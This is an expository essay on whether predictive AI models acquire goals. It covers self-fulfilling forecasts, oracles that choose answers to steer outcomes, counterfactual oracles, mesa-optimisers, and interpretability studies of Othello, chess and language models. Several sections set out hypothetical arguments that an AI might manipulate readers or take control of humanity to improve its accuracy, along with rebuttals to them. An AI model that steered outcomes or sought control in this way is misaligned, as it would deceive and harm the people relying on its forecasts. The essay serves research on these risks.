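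They then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article each user would click and put one type of article at the top. Seeing an article at the top made users more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often, so some drift was inevitable. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training with 20 networks raised accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed to a single type of user sooner. The additional drift appeared only in networks with an accuracy above 60%, and below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

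Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any sacrifice it makes. This reduced failures in the two small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and stopped Q-learning from cooperating. It did not work in the news simulation, possibly because the copies drifted apart and came to require different predictions.

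These experiments show that changing the training procedure can produce steering even with the same loss function, but they are weak evidence about goals inside a model. The predictor in the first test is just two adjustable numbers. Once frozen, it would keep predicting above 0.5 even if doing so began to make its next task harder, so it lacks the adaptation that goal-directed behaviour requires. The model and its outer loop together would adapt, but only in the sense that a thermostat adapts if its designers are counted as part of it. The environments were also built so that a single simple change would improve performance. Steering real people through a long series of forecasts would be much harder to find by copying and random variation.

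### When feedback begins only after training

Many predictors learn from an archive and begin to influence their targets only once people use them. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider this case for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Since the archive has no examples in which the oracle's answer affected the outcome, it can't distinguish between these policies:

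- Predict what would happen if nobody received an answer.
- Predict what will happen once people have the answer, by finding a fixed point.
- Find all the fixed points and report the one with the best expected score.

All three give the same forecasts on the archive and have the same loss, but they may differ in use. Suppose an event would have an 80% chance of happening if the oracle answered 80%, and a 30% chance if it answered 30%. The expected log loss is 0.500 for the first answer and 0.611 for the second, so an oracle that maximised its score would report 80%. An oracle that only reported its estimates would not favour either answer.

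Hudson and Treutlein also describe policies that optimise for more than the current question. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy over time would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would do better if people asked it nothing. The next question in the archive never depends on the last answer, so these policies also fit the archive equally well.

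They think ordinary training could plausibly produce oracles that treat each question separately, but is unlikely to produce one that ignores every effect of its answers. They do give a reason to expect honest reporting. Every policy has to estimate the probabilities, but a score-maximising oracle needs further calculations to decide what to report. These calculations never improve the score on the archive, so simplicity bias should work against them.

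This argument seems strong for a narrow model. To choose between fixed points, a bank-run predictor would need some representation of f, the way readers respond to its forecasts. If its data contain only balance sheets and withdrawals, they don't describe that response.

The argument is weaker if the archive includes forecasts by other people. A model could then learn that published warnings often come before runs, which is a legitimate way to reduce its loss. Suppose engineers later fill the "published forecast" field with the model's own output, and rerun the model until its input and output agree. The combined system now searches for fixed points, although nobody trained it to. It would have no preference for the more predictable one, and the result would depend on the first number the engineers entered. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* makes a related point,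 that a predictor could make self-fulfilling prophecies merely because it believes that extremely good predictors exist. (Whether a model could infer its own existence from such data is a separate matter.)

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) dramatises these worries with a general forecasting system built only to be accurate. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them and the price rises. One answer in the story is that the learning algorithm only adjusts predictions towards what happened, and does not search for predictions that would make the world more predictable. The story also raises a less obvious danger, which arises if parts of the system gain influence by predicting well, as traders do in a prediction market. A part could then gain influence by causing surprising events that only it had foreseen. Both problems depend on the system continuing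 to learn after people start to use it. If the model is frozen, its parts cannot gain influence from their latest successes.

Steven Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) describes how a system without any such reward might still choose an answer for its effects. The system completes the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is …", and its users then feed it articles about whichever material it names. Suppose the options are pyrite and hematite, and the system has learned that articles on pyrite tend to be confusing while those on hematite are clear. If it scores each answer by how coherent the whole expected text is, including the later articles, it may pick hematite because those articles will be easier to predict.

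A commenter called interstice objected that a consistent set of probabilities does not work like this. Suppose the system gives pyrite a 60% chance, followed by any of 1,000 equally likely articles, and hematite a 40% chance, followed by any of ten equally likely articles. Each complete text about pyrite has a probability of 0.06% and each one about hematite 4%, so a search for the single most probable text would return one about hematite. But the 1,000 texts about pyrite add up to 60%, so a system that draws its answer at random from its own probabilities will name pyrite 60% of the time.

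Byrnes accepted that the preference for hematite would be illogical, but thought a system that compares possible contexts using rough rules of thumb might still have it. This is reasonable, since a network's probabilities are never perfectly consistent. It also means the way engineers extract an answer can matter as much as training. For instance, a weather service that asked for the single most probable ten-day sequence would get a forecast of unusually predictable weather, even though the forecast would not affect the real weather.

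### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

One remedy is to ask about a world in which the forecast has no influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no score at all. Its reward is

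R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the answer o stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule that compares o with the true value F. Since only unread answers earn anything, the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees it.

The test used 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If investors saw the forecast, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if investors saw a forecast of 6, while a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. A small neural network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when forecasts were hidden, but its error when investors saw them never fell to zero.

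This inaccuracy comes with the method, and in a bank run it could be serious. Suppose the chance of a run is 60% without any forecast. The counterfactual answer is then 60%, but publishing it makes a run 99% likely. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the question describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads the answer knows that the question's premise is false. The counterfactual answer is still useful for some purposes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want a prediction that will turn out false because they acted on it.

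Hiding one oracle's answer is also not enough if people can read another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second has influenced. Hudson and Treutlein extend this to two companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of computer chips. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's. The two oracles can settle only on fixed points, which the method was meant to avoid.

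Heitzig would let the forecast influence people but remove the choice between fixed points. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, which it builds by a rule. It starts with the chance of a bank run if it gives no answer, then adds the chance that would result from each answer the set already allows, and continues until nothing new appears. If the chance without a forecast is 20%, the oracle reports just 20%. If it is 60%, the oracle has to add 99%, and then stops if readers react to "60% or 99%" as they would to 99%. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between fixed points to the program code around their Predictor, which uses explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig offers the rule as a replacement for that step. The rule still requires good estimates of how people would react to answers they have never received.

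### Narrow models that influence their targets

Perdomo and colleagues list traffic, credit, crime, recommendations and stock prices as areas where forecasts affect outcomes. The table compares these areas with the weather and protein models.

| What the model predicts | What happens when people act on the prediction | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Airlines reschedule flights, but the rain is the same | None |
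| Protein shapes | Biologists choose experiments, but the shapes are the same | None |
| The fastest driving route | Drivers crowd onto it | Self-defeating |
| Whether a borrower will default | The bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes default likelier | Self-fulfilling |
| Where crimes will occur | Police patrol there and may deter them | Self-defeating |
| Which articles a user will click | Users see more of the same and their tastes change | Often self-fulfilling |
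| Stock prices | Traders buy shares that the model expects to rise | Often self-fulfilling |

The driving example comes from the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Predictions can also do harm by changing outcomes when no part of the model is aiming at that result. Krueger and colleagues describe a medical model that rated asthma patients as having a low risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated such patients more aggressively in the past. If doctors had relied on the model and treated these patients less, its predictions would have become dangerously wrong.

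Recommenders come closest to the conditions in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. They retrain on behaviour that earlier versions influenced, and companies often compare versions on live users and keep the one with the best results. The same selection would not reward a rain model for steering, because rain does not respond to forecasts, so f′ and the second term of the slope are both zero. That would change if the airport used the same model to predict flight delays. Airlines reschedule flights when they expect delays, so each forecast would affect its own target. Choosing the version with the lowest error in use could then favour one that made delays easier to predict.

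## Does accurate prediction require searching or planning inside the model?

If planning makes forecasts more accurate, training can favour models that plan, even when the dataset is fixed and the model is never rewarded for influencing outcomes. A model that learned to plan in this way might then plan toward other goals, or pursue accuracy by means that nobody intended.

### Choosing what to compute

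A forecaster with limited time can't follow up every clue, so it has to choose. Yudkowsky built an argument on this in a 2008 essay. The computer scientists Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct it roughly as follows:

- Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
- Those decisions must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
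- Most goals are easiest to reach after gaining complete control over humanity and everything it owns.
- The part of the model that directs attention will recognise this and act on it.

Cohen and Hutter discuss models trained to imitate people, and the danger they consider is human extinction. But their argument starts from prediction in general, so it would also apply to a model that forecasts rain.

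A model can choose what to attend to without planning anything. In a transformer, "attention" is a formula. The network computes a score s for each thing it could read and turns the scores into weights:

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

It then averages its inputs using those weights. If a rain model scores three weather stations at 2, 1 and 0, their readings get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training has adjusted the scores so that the weights usually help the model predict. The formula doesn't calculate what would happen if the model read one station instead of another.

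Harder problems may need more than this. In an online discussion with fellow alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano said he thought something vaguely "consequentialist", meaning that it chooses by expected results, is an important part of how people reason about hard problems. They pick a strategy, decide what to explore and ignore the rest. He found it unclear which prediction problems require this kind of reasoning. He mentioned a rule of thumb that engineers can directly train a network to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. His main example of a problem that needs more was predicting an intelligent agent. He added that if a predictor has to work in only one domain, that domain may be easy enough to tackle directly.

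Taylor put weather forecasting somewhere in the middle of the range of how much planning prediction requires. Very good forecasts would probably need primitive planning, such as deciding to simulate the clouds in an important region. A network could learn which simulations to run if training reinforced each choice according to how much it changed the forecast's accuracy. She expected primitive planning to be enough for decent weather forecasts, but not for predicting what a person will write after hours of original research.

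Another participant answered that a model can learn to predict planners without a built-in planning faculty, just as it can learn to predict weather without a built-in weather faculty. Taylor agreed that training could produce planning that nobody had designed or understood, and she saw this as a reason to worry about models that predict people. Weather prediction looks much less worrying. Conventional hurricane models already concentrate computation on the storm, using a rule that moves a patch of finer grid along with it. A learned rule might select regions better, but it would still be selecting among regions to simulate.

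### When a search is shorter than a table

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined when training would produce a mesa-optimiser. They expect learned search where tasks vary a lot, where the model's capacity is limited, and where there are too many right answers to memorise.

Suppose that a model receives the map of a maze and has to name the best first step: north, south, east or west. Each answer takes 2 bits, so a table of answers for N mazes takes 2N bits. A program that searches for the shortest route might take 10,000 bits, however many mazes there are. The two are equally long when

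2N = 10,000, or N = 5,000

For 1,000 mazes, the table takes 2,000 bits and is a fifth as long as the search program. For a million mazes, it takes 2 million bits and is 200 times as long as the program. The search program also solves mazes that were not in the training data, which the table can't do.

Hubinger and colleagues express the trade-off more generally. Suppose that training has P bits of optimisation to spend across N different situations. If it spends x of them on building an inner search, which then contributes f(x) bits in every situation, each situation gets

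(P − x)/N + f(x)

In the maze example, x is 10,000 and f(x) is 2. Building the search gains 2 bits per maze and loses 10,000/N, so there is again a net gain above 5,000 mazes. As situations become more varied, training can do less for each one directly, and a mechanism that works in all of them helps more.

Suppose the task is to predict how many metres a ball has fallen after t seconds. A table of 1,000 answers at 10 bits each takes 10,000 bits, while the formula 4.9t² might take 100. A program could also search by trying distances until one satisfied the law of gravity. But it would need the formula to test each distance, plus code to generate and compare the distances, so it would always be longer than the formula alone.

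Variety therefore favours any short procedure that works everywhere, and search is only one such procedure. Even in a maze, if it has no loops, a program can instead block every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only the route from start to exit is left. This method is short and general, but it never compares routes.

Searching also takes time, which the count of bits leaves out. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If each layer can extend a search by only one square, a network with 24 layers can't find a route of 100 squares this way, however short the search program is. Rules of thumb that are usually right may then give a lower loss than an unfinished search.

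Narrow domains can meet the conditions. Chess has too many positions to memorise, and no known formula gives the best move, so a chess predictor could well benefit from looking ahead. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question. Predicting protein shapes is another candidate. If each of 100 building blocks in a chain could take any of three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, and some conventional programs search among such shapes for one with low energy. A network might learn a similar search, or it might learn shortcuts that predict the shape directly from the sequence.

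Weather forecasting relies mostly on simulation, which applies the same equations repeatedly to work out what follows from present conditions, without comparing alternatives. But measurements of the atmosphere are patchy, so forecasters also have to estimate the simulation's starting conditions. Since the 1990s, major weather services have done this with an explicit search that adjusts the estimated state of the atmosphere until the simulation matches recent measurements as closely as possible. This fits the definition of an inner search, and it has run every day for decades without giving the forecasts any tendency to steer outcomes.

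### From searching to steering

People wrote that search and chose what it could adjust. Those who expect goals to emerge argue that a learned search would have no such limits. In their view, a capable model makes thousands of small decisions about what to read, what to compute and when to stop, and training has shaped them all to make its predictions more accurate. It does well on hard problems because its methods are general. If the model later became able to obtain more computing power, or to make its targets easier to predict, those methods would naturally extend to doing so.

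The maze calculation suggests that, when a model is trained on a fixed archive, more data strengthens the case for search but not for steering. A search program adds 10,000 bits once and saves 2 bits on every maze, so it reduces the total length once there are more than 5,000 mazes. If steering takes another 3,000 bits to describe who reads the answers, how they react and which reactions to prefer, those bits save nothing on any maze, and the total stays 3,000 bits longer however many mazes there are.

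If the right answer does not depend on the effects of giving it, a model does not need to work through those effects to find it. Critics of this argument point out that the answers to many useful questions do depend on their effects. A good design for a fusion rocket is one that works once people have built it, and a good cancer treatment is one that leaves the patient healthy. A model could consider an imaginary world in which imaginary engineers build the rocket, much as a chess program considers an imaginary board, but the critics doubt that this is any simpler than reasoning about the real world. Their objection has some force for models that design things, but very little for the rain model, because the right answer is already in the archive before the model produces anything.

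Gradient descent would also have to pass through unfinished planners to reach a finished one. An unfinished planner would sometimes distort a forecast to bring about a later effect, and training would then weaken the cause of the distortion. One answer is that a weak planner would not yet detect any opportunity to steer, so it would forecast exactly as a harmless model does, while a strong one could detect when it was being trained and forecast normally then. That would explain how a steering model could survive training, but not why training would produce one, since a model that forecasts normally during training and crashes in use would survive equally well. The answer also assumes situational awareness, which a model trained on a weather archive has no obvious way to acquire.

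#### What an attention-director would believe

Cohen and Hutter grant for the sake of argument that a predictor contains a subagent, a part that directs attention and has accuracy as its goal. The subagent could decide to take over the world to improve its accuracy only if it believed its choices affected the world, so they compare two models it might have of the consequences of its choices.

- Model N covers only the computation that produces the prediction, and it stops when that computation ends.
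- Model M has the subagent's choices controlling a computer on Earth, and affecting the rest of the planet through it.

Both models fit the subagent's whole past, because its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation before the computation finished. An unusual calculation could in principle make the hardware misbehave and leak a signal, but engineers design computers to prevent this, and a subagent that did not already believe it could affect the outside world would have no reason to look for such a leak. Model N is much simpler, so by Occam's razor the subagent should act on it. It would lose nothing by doing so, because its goal is accuracy and the prediction is complete by the time the computation ends.

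Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M adds complexity however much the subagent already knows about Earth. They are replying to the objection that a subagent that predicts people well must already know a great deal about Earth, which includes the computer, so Model M seems to add no complexity. A subagent choosing between actions has to work out what would happen under each of them, but even a complete description of Earth covers only the action it does take. To evaluate the others, Model M needs an extra rule that sets the state of one particular computer to match each option in turn.

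For the rain model, even the first step of the objection fails. Its data contain no computers, so Model M would have to supply both the relevant part of the planet and the rule. The rebuttal is weaker if engineers retrain the model on data that its own forecasts have influenced, because some inputs then partly reflect earlier outputs. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the subagent weighs explanations much as a careful scientist would, and a trained network may be messier. But a messy routine that only assigns scores to inputs has no beliefs about the planet, so the argument for a takeover would not apply to it either.

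### A plan that nobody carries out

Yudkowsky made the related point in a 2023 Twitter post that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal) must be able to do those things itself. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, the routine that does means-end reasoning will probably identify gaining control over people as the best way to achieve its ends, and will therefore do so.

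They object that the argument conflates two kinds of reasoning. People plan fairly well but a bit lazily, and a model that predicts human behaviour needs to reproduce that kind of planning. It has no evident use for a planner that would seize every resource within reach, because nobody in its data plans like that.

Their more basic objection is that a planning routine only produces a plan and does not carry it out. The routine's inputs are a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions cause. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that can send emails and operate a bank account. The routine returns a list of keystrokes. No factory receives an order unless something else presses the keys, and the argument includes no reason to think any part of the predictor would do that.

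The one exception would be a routine whose available actions were to write particular values into the computer's memory, and whose output went to exactly those places. Finishing the plan would then also carry it out. But imitating human planning never requires giving the routine those actions. A chess predictor, for example, might use a planning routine to work out how White could trap the black queen. The routine would compare legal chess moves, not actions such as sending an email, and its result would go to the part of the network that assigns probabilities to moves.

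This rebuttal shows that planning ability alone is not enough for goal-directed behaviour. Something would have to connect that ability to a goal about the world and to actions that affect the world, and training on prediction errors from an archive of chess games does nothing to build that connection. The rebuttal doesn't prove that a planning routine could never end up with different inputs, because real networks do not keep their routines separate or give each one clearly defined inputs.

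### Is "optimal" simpler than "human"?

In 2019, David Krueger, who also led the experiments on population-based training, suggested a different way that a model could acquire goals. The optimal way to achieve something may be simpler to describe than the way a human would achieve it. A model that imitates people might therefore learn "do this optimally" as the simplest account of some of their actions, and then apply it in new situations. Krueger argued that the optimal way to do almost anything begins with gaining control over humanity.

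Cohen and Hutter answer that the data would distinguish the two descriptions. A chess example shows how quickly. Suppose that in a certain kind of position people find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake. A model of human play that forecasts 60% and 40% has an average loss of

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

A model that expects optimal play, and gives the best move 99%, has an average loss of

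−0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01 = 1.848

The difference is 1.175 nats per position, or about 1,700 bits over 1,000 positions. The description of "optimal" would therefore have to be at least 1,700 bits shorter than the description of "human" to explain the games better.

In some situations, everything people did may happen to have been optimal. Even then, according to Cohen and Hutter, the model has to fit the whole dataset. A rule that people act like people in most contexts but like perfect optimisers in three special ones is more complicated than a rule that they always act like people. Engineers also couldn't easily assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise them.

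Cohen and Hutter also separate two meanings of "optimal". One is very careful work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper. The other is extreme action, such as taking over the world to make certain that the paper succeeds. No human has done the second, so it doesn't fit any record of human behaviour. Even if the two descriptions differ by only a small change, a messy learning system is unlikely to settle on the wrong one. Training scores a model on its own fit to the data, not on the fit of similar models, and an advanced learning algorithm will probably make a small change that improves the fit.

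This last answer depends on the difference being visible in the data. In simple chess endings, strong players nearly always find the best move, so a predictor might learn to compute optimal play there. That would be harmless, because "best" has a short definition in terms of the board. A definition that also included distracting the opponent would be longer and would predict the recorded moves no better.

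### Does varied training favour general strategies?

In the maze calculation, search becomes more attractive as the number of mazes grows. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make some traits more common in a model during training, and the researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

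A simple calculation shows why breadth could matter. Suppose training lasts 40 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that works on that round's task. Each task has its own trick. One general strategy works on every task, but it starts out about a million (2^20) times rarer than any trick.

| Number of tasks | Doublings of each trick | Doublings of the general strategy | General strategy compared with each trick at the end |
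|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | A million times rarer |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | Equally common |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | About 65,000 times as common |

The total amount of training is the same in each row. With ten tasks, each trick gets only four rounds of reinforcement, while the general strategy gets all 40. (Real reinforcement learning is less generous to rare strategies, because it reinforces a strategy only when the model tries it.)

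*Physics of RL* also reports a scaling law in its toy model. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between training runs where reward-seeking wins and runs where it loses is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the diversity needed for it to win by about the same factor.

Both of these models are about reinforcement learning, so they apply to predictors only by analogy. The analogy is reassuring for a predictor with a single task, because in the table's first row the general strategy has no advantage over the trick when there are no other tasks on which it could get extra reinforcement. A rain forecaster trained on one airport's archive is close to that case.

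However, the number of tasks a model has depends partly on how we describe them. A global weather model has to forecast monsoons, blizzards and sea breezes, and one could count these as separate tasks. Training on many tasks favours whatever is useful in all of them. Across graded reinforcement learning tasks, that includes working out what the grader rewards. Monsoons, blizzards and sea breezes all involve the physics of moving air, so training on them favours learning that physics.

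## What have experiments found inside trained predictive models?

Researchers have looked inside networks that predict board games, sequences of numbers, rhymes, planetary orbits, proteins, genomes and weather. Some of these networks contain a world model, which is an internal record of the situation that produced the data. For example, a network given only a list of moves can keep a record of the discs on the board. A network with a world model doesn't necessarily have an inner search, and even one that does may not use it for steering.

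The source of the data also matters. A network that predicts the moves of a player who is trying to win may contain planning because the player planned those moves. Weather data doesn't come from planning, so planning inside a network that predicts the weather would need another explanation.

### An internal Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flipping any of the opponent's discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move from a list of the squares played so far. The network received no rules and no picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

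On new games, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new network on the rest, the error rate was still 0.02%.

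Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. In the best layer, the probe misread 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games, 9.4% for the one trained on championship games and about 25% for an untrained network. When they altered the activity so that the probe read a white disc as black, the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. The network therefore uses its internal record of the board to make its predictions.

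Only probes that were small neural networks worked well, and simpler linear probes always got more than 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes work well with those labels, and simple vector arithmetic on the network's activity is enough to control the predicted moves.

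A network can learn a world model from random games, which have no strategy and in which no agent chose the moves. Predicting which moves are legal requires keeping track of the board, but it doesn't require comparing plans.

The record may also be incomplete. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them further to output the board itself. The resulting boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover just enough of the board to work out what is legal. (Rofin and colleagues did find that their Othello network represented squares with no bearing on the next move, so the record can go further than that.)

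### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network alone. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move after a single pass through 15 layers. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

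Rules of thumb are enough for many chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues needed hard positions. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning line, and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They looked for signs of the rook move, the third of these moves, while the network was still choosing the first.

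- They changed a small detail of the position so that a different move was best, and ran the network on this altered version. They then copied its activity, one square and one layer at a time, into a run on the original position. This is activation patching. Copying the activity at the third move's destination lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the 61 squares with no special role lowered it by only 0.55.
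- One component, called an attention head, often carries information from the destination of the third move to that of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. That was a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 numbers in the head's attention pattern to zero.
- A probe could read the destination of the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network it managed 15%.

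Together, these tests are strong evidence that Leela computes future moves and uses them to choose its current one. However, each test followed only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares different lines, which an internal search would require.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested a chess network on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if it weighs the lines against each other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh. The study can't rule out that all of this is sophisticated pattern matching.

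*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves in a newer Leela network. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another move, a pawn capture, 35.8%. They traced the checkmating move's lower probability to pathways that overestimated the importance of a defensive pawn.

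Any network that outputs probabilities compares its options in a minimal sense, even one that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Leela differs because the probability it assigns to a move depends on later moves it has computed, apparently along more than one line of play. This is probably enough to call the computation a shallow inner search.

#### Solutions that the network discards

The search does not always determine the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was a different one. The network solved 23,601 similar puzzles. In 45.6% of the "forgotten" puzzles, the correct line ended in checkmate.

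When researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead was working normally. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose in 97% of cases. The later layers increasingly favoured safe, quiet moves over sacrifices and attacks. Adjusting the network's activity to weaken this preference recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

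The network's failure to play a checkmate it had already found suggests that the whole network isn't organised around winning. Look-ahead seems to be one influence on its forecast, alongside a general preference for safety that is usually right. This doesn't prove that the network lacks a goal, since people who badly want to win also miss checkmates. But it means that researchers who find a search inside a network still have to show that the search controls what the network does.

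#### Where the look-ahead came from

According to Jenner and colleagues, this Leela network learned from records of searches by an earlier model. For each position, the records show what share of the search's visits went to each legal move. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move, for example, the network's target for that move is 75%. Training used the cross-entropy loss on these fixed records, so the network is a predictive model, even though people use it to play.

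It is the clearest case so far of a narrow predictor with something like planning inside. But its data came from a program that looked ahead in order to win, and one good way to predict the result of a search is to carry out part of it. The experiments therefore support the claim that training can produce search when searching improves predictions, but they don't show whether this would also happen with data that no agent produced.

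### Strong chess from supervised training

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates, using the resulting 15.3 billion examples. To choose a move in a game, they used ordinary program code that runs the largest model on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

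The model was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299, well below the 2711 of Stockfish with the time limit used to produce the training data.

These results show how well a network can play without a separate search program, but Ruoss and colleagues did not study its internal mechanisms. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network may also look ahead internally, because it resembles Leela in design and strength. Some evidence suggests that it relies heavily on familiar patterns. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The pieces still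 move the same way, so a program that searched using the rules should lose much less strength.

The preference for winning is also easy to locate here. The network only estimates how good each move is, and the code around it picks the move with the highest rating. If engineers changed one line to pick the lowest rating instead, the program would play to lose, using the same network.

The training data are full of goals, since people trying to win produced the positions and an engine that searches for winning moves produced the estimates. (Whether a model can outplay the players it learned from, and what that would mean, is a separate matter.)

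### An optimiser that fits a sequence

The best evidence of optimisation without agents in the data comes from much simpler predictors. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences in which a hidden rule produces each element from the previous ones. The rule differs between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the elements so far.

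The simplest version uses single numbers. After 8, 4 and 2, a predictor might assume that each number is some constant Φ times the last, and choose Φ to minimise the squared error so far:

L(Φ) = ½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)²

At Φ = 0, the slope is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1/80 gives Φ = 40/80 = 0.5, so the predicted next number is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In the experiments, each element was a list of numbers and Φ was a matrix, and reaching a good fit generally took several steps.

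Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent while it processes a sequence, without changing its weights. They then trained networks to reduce prediction error. The weights of the trained one-layer networks closely matched those in the proof. In standard transformers with seven attention layers, the error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it does for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm.

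Researchers call the result a mesa-optimiser. It counts as an inner search, and it arose in a network trained only on data from randomly generated equations. But it searches for a formula that fits the numbers the network has already received. A better fit improves the forecast and does not involve anything outside the sequence.

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested how such an optimiser handles a new task. They gave the trained networks a list that alternated between questions and answers: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The useful pairs are each x with its own y. But the networks had learned to relate every element to the next, so they also used y₁ to predict x₂, although the two are unrelated. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs. The predictions were worse than they could have been, and the errors rose for a while before they fell.

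Researchers who worry about mesa-optimisers expect this kind of failure, in which an inner criterion that suited the training data stays fixed when the task changes. Here the mismatch made the networks worse at fitting numbers but did not give them a preference about anything else.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models provide only indirect evidence, because they are not narrow and learn mostly from text written by people who plan their sentences. But they show how easily a test can overstate planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its internal activity represented candidate words for the end of that line. Suppressing one candidate and inserting another at the line break changed the ending, but the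 same edits at other points had no effect.

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes similar circuits in other language models. By contrast, Ma and Rui found in *Where's the Plan?* that few models use information about the coming rhyme. They tested three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the rhyme from the activity at the line break, and it did so better in larger models. But intervening on that activity showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it.

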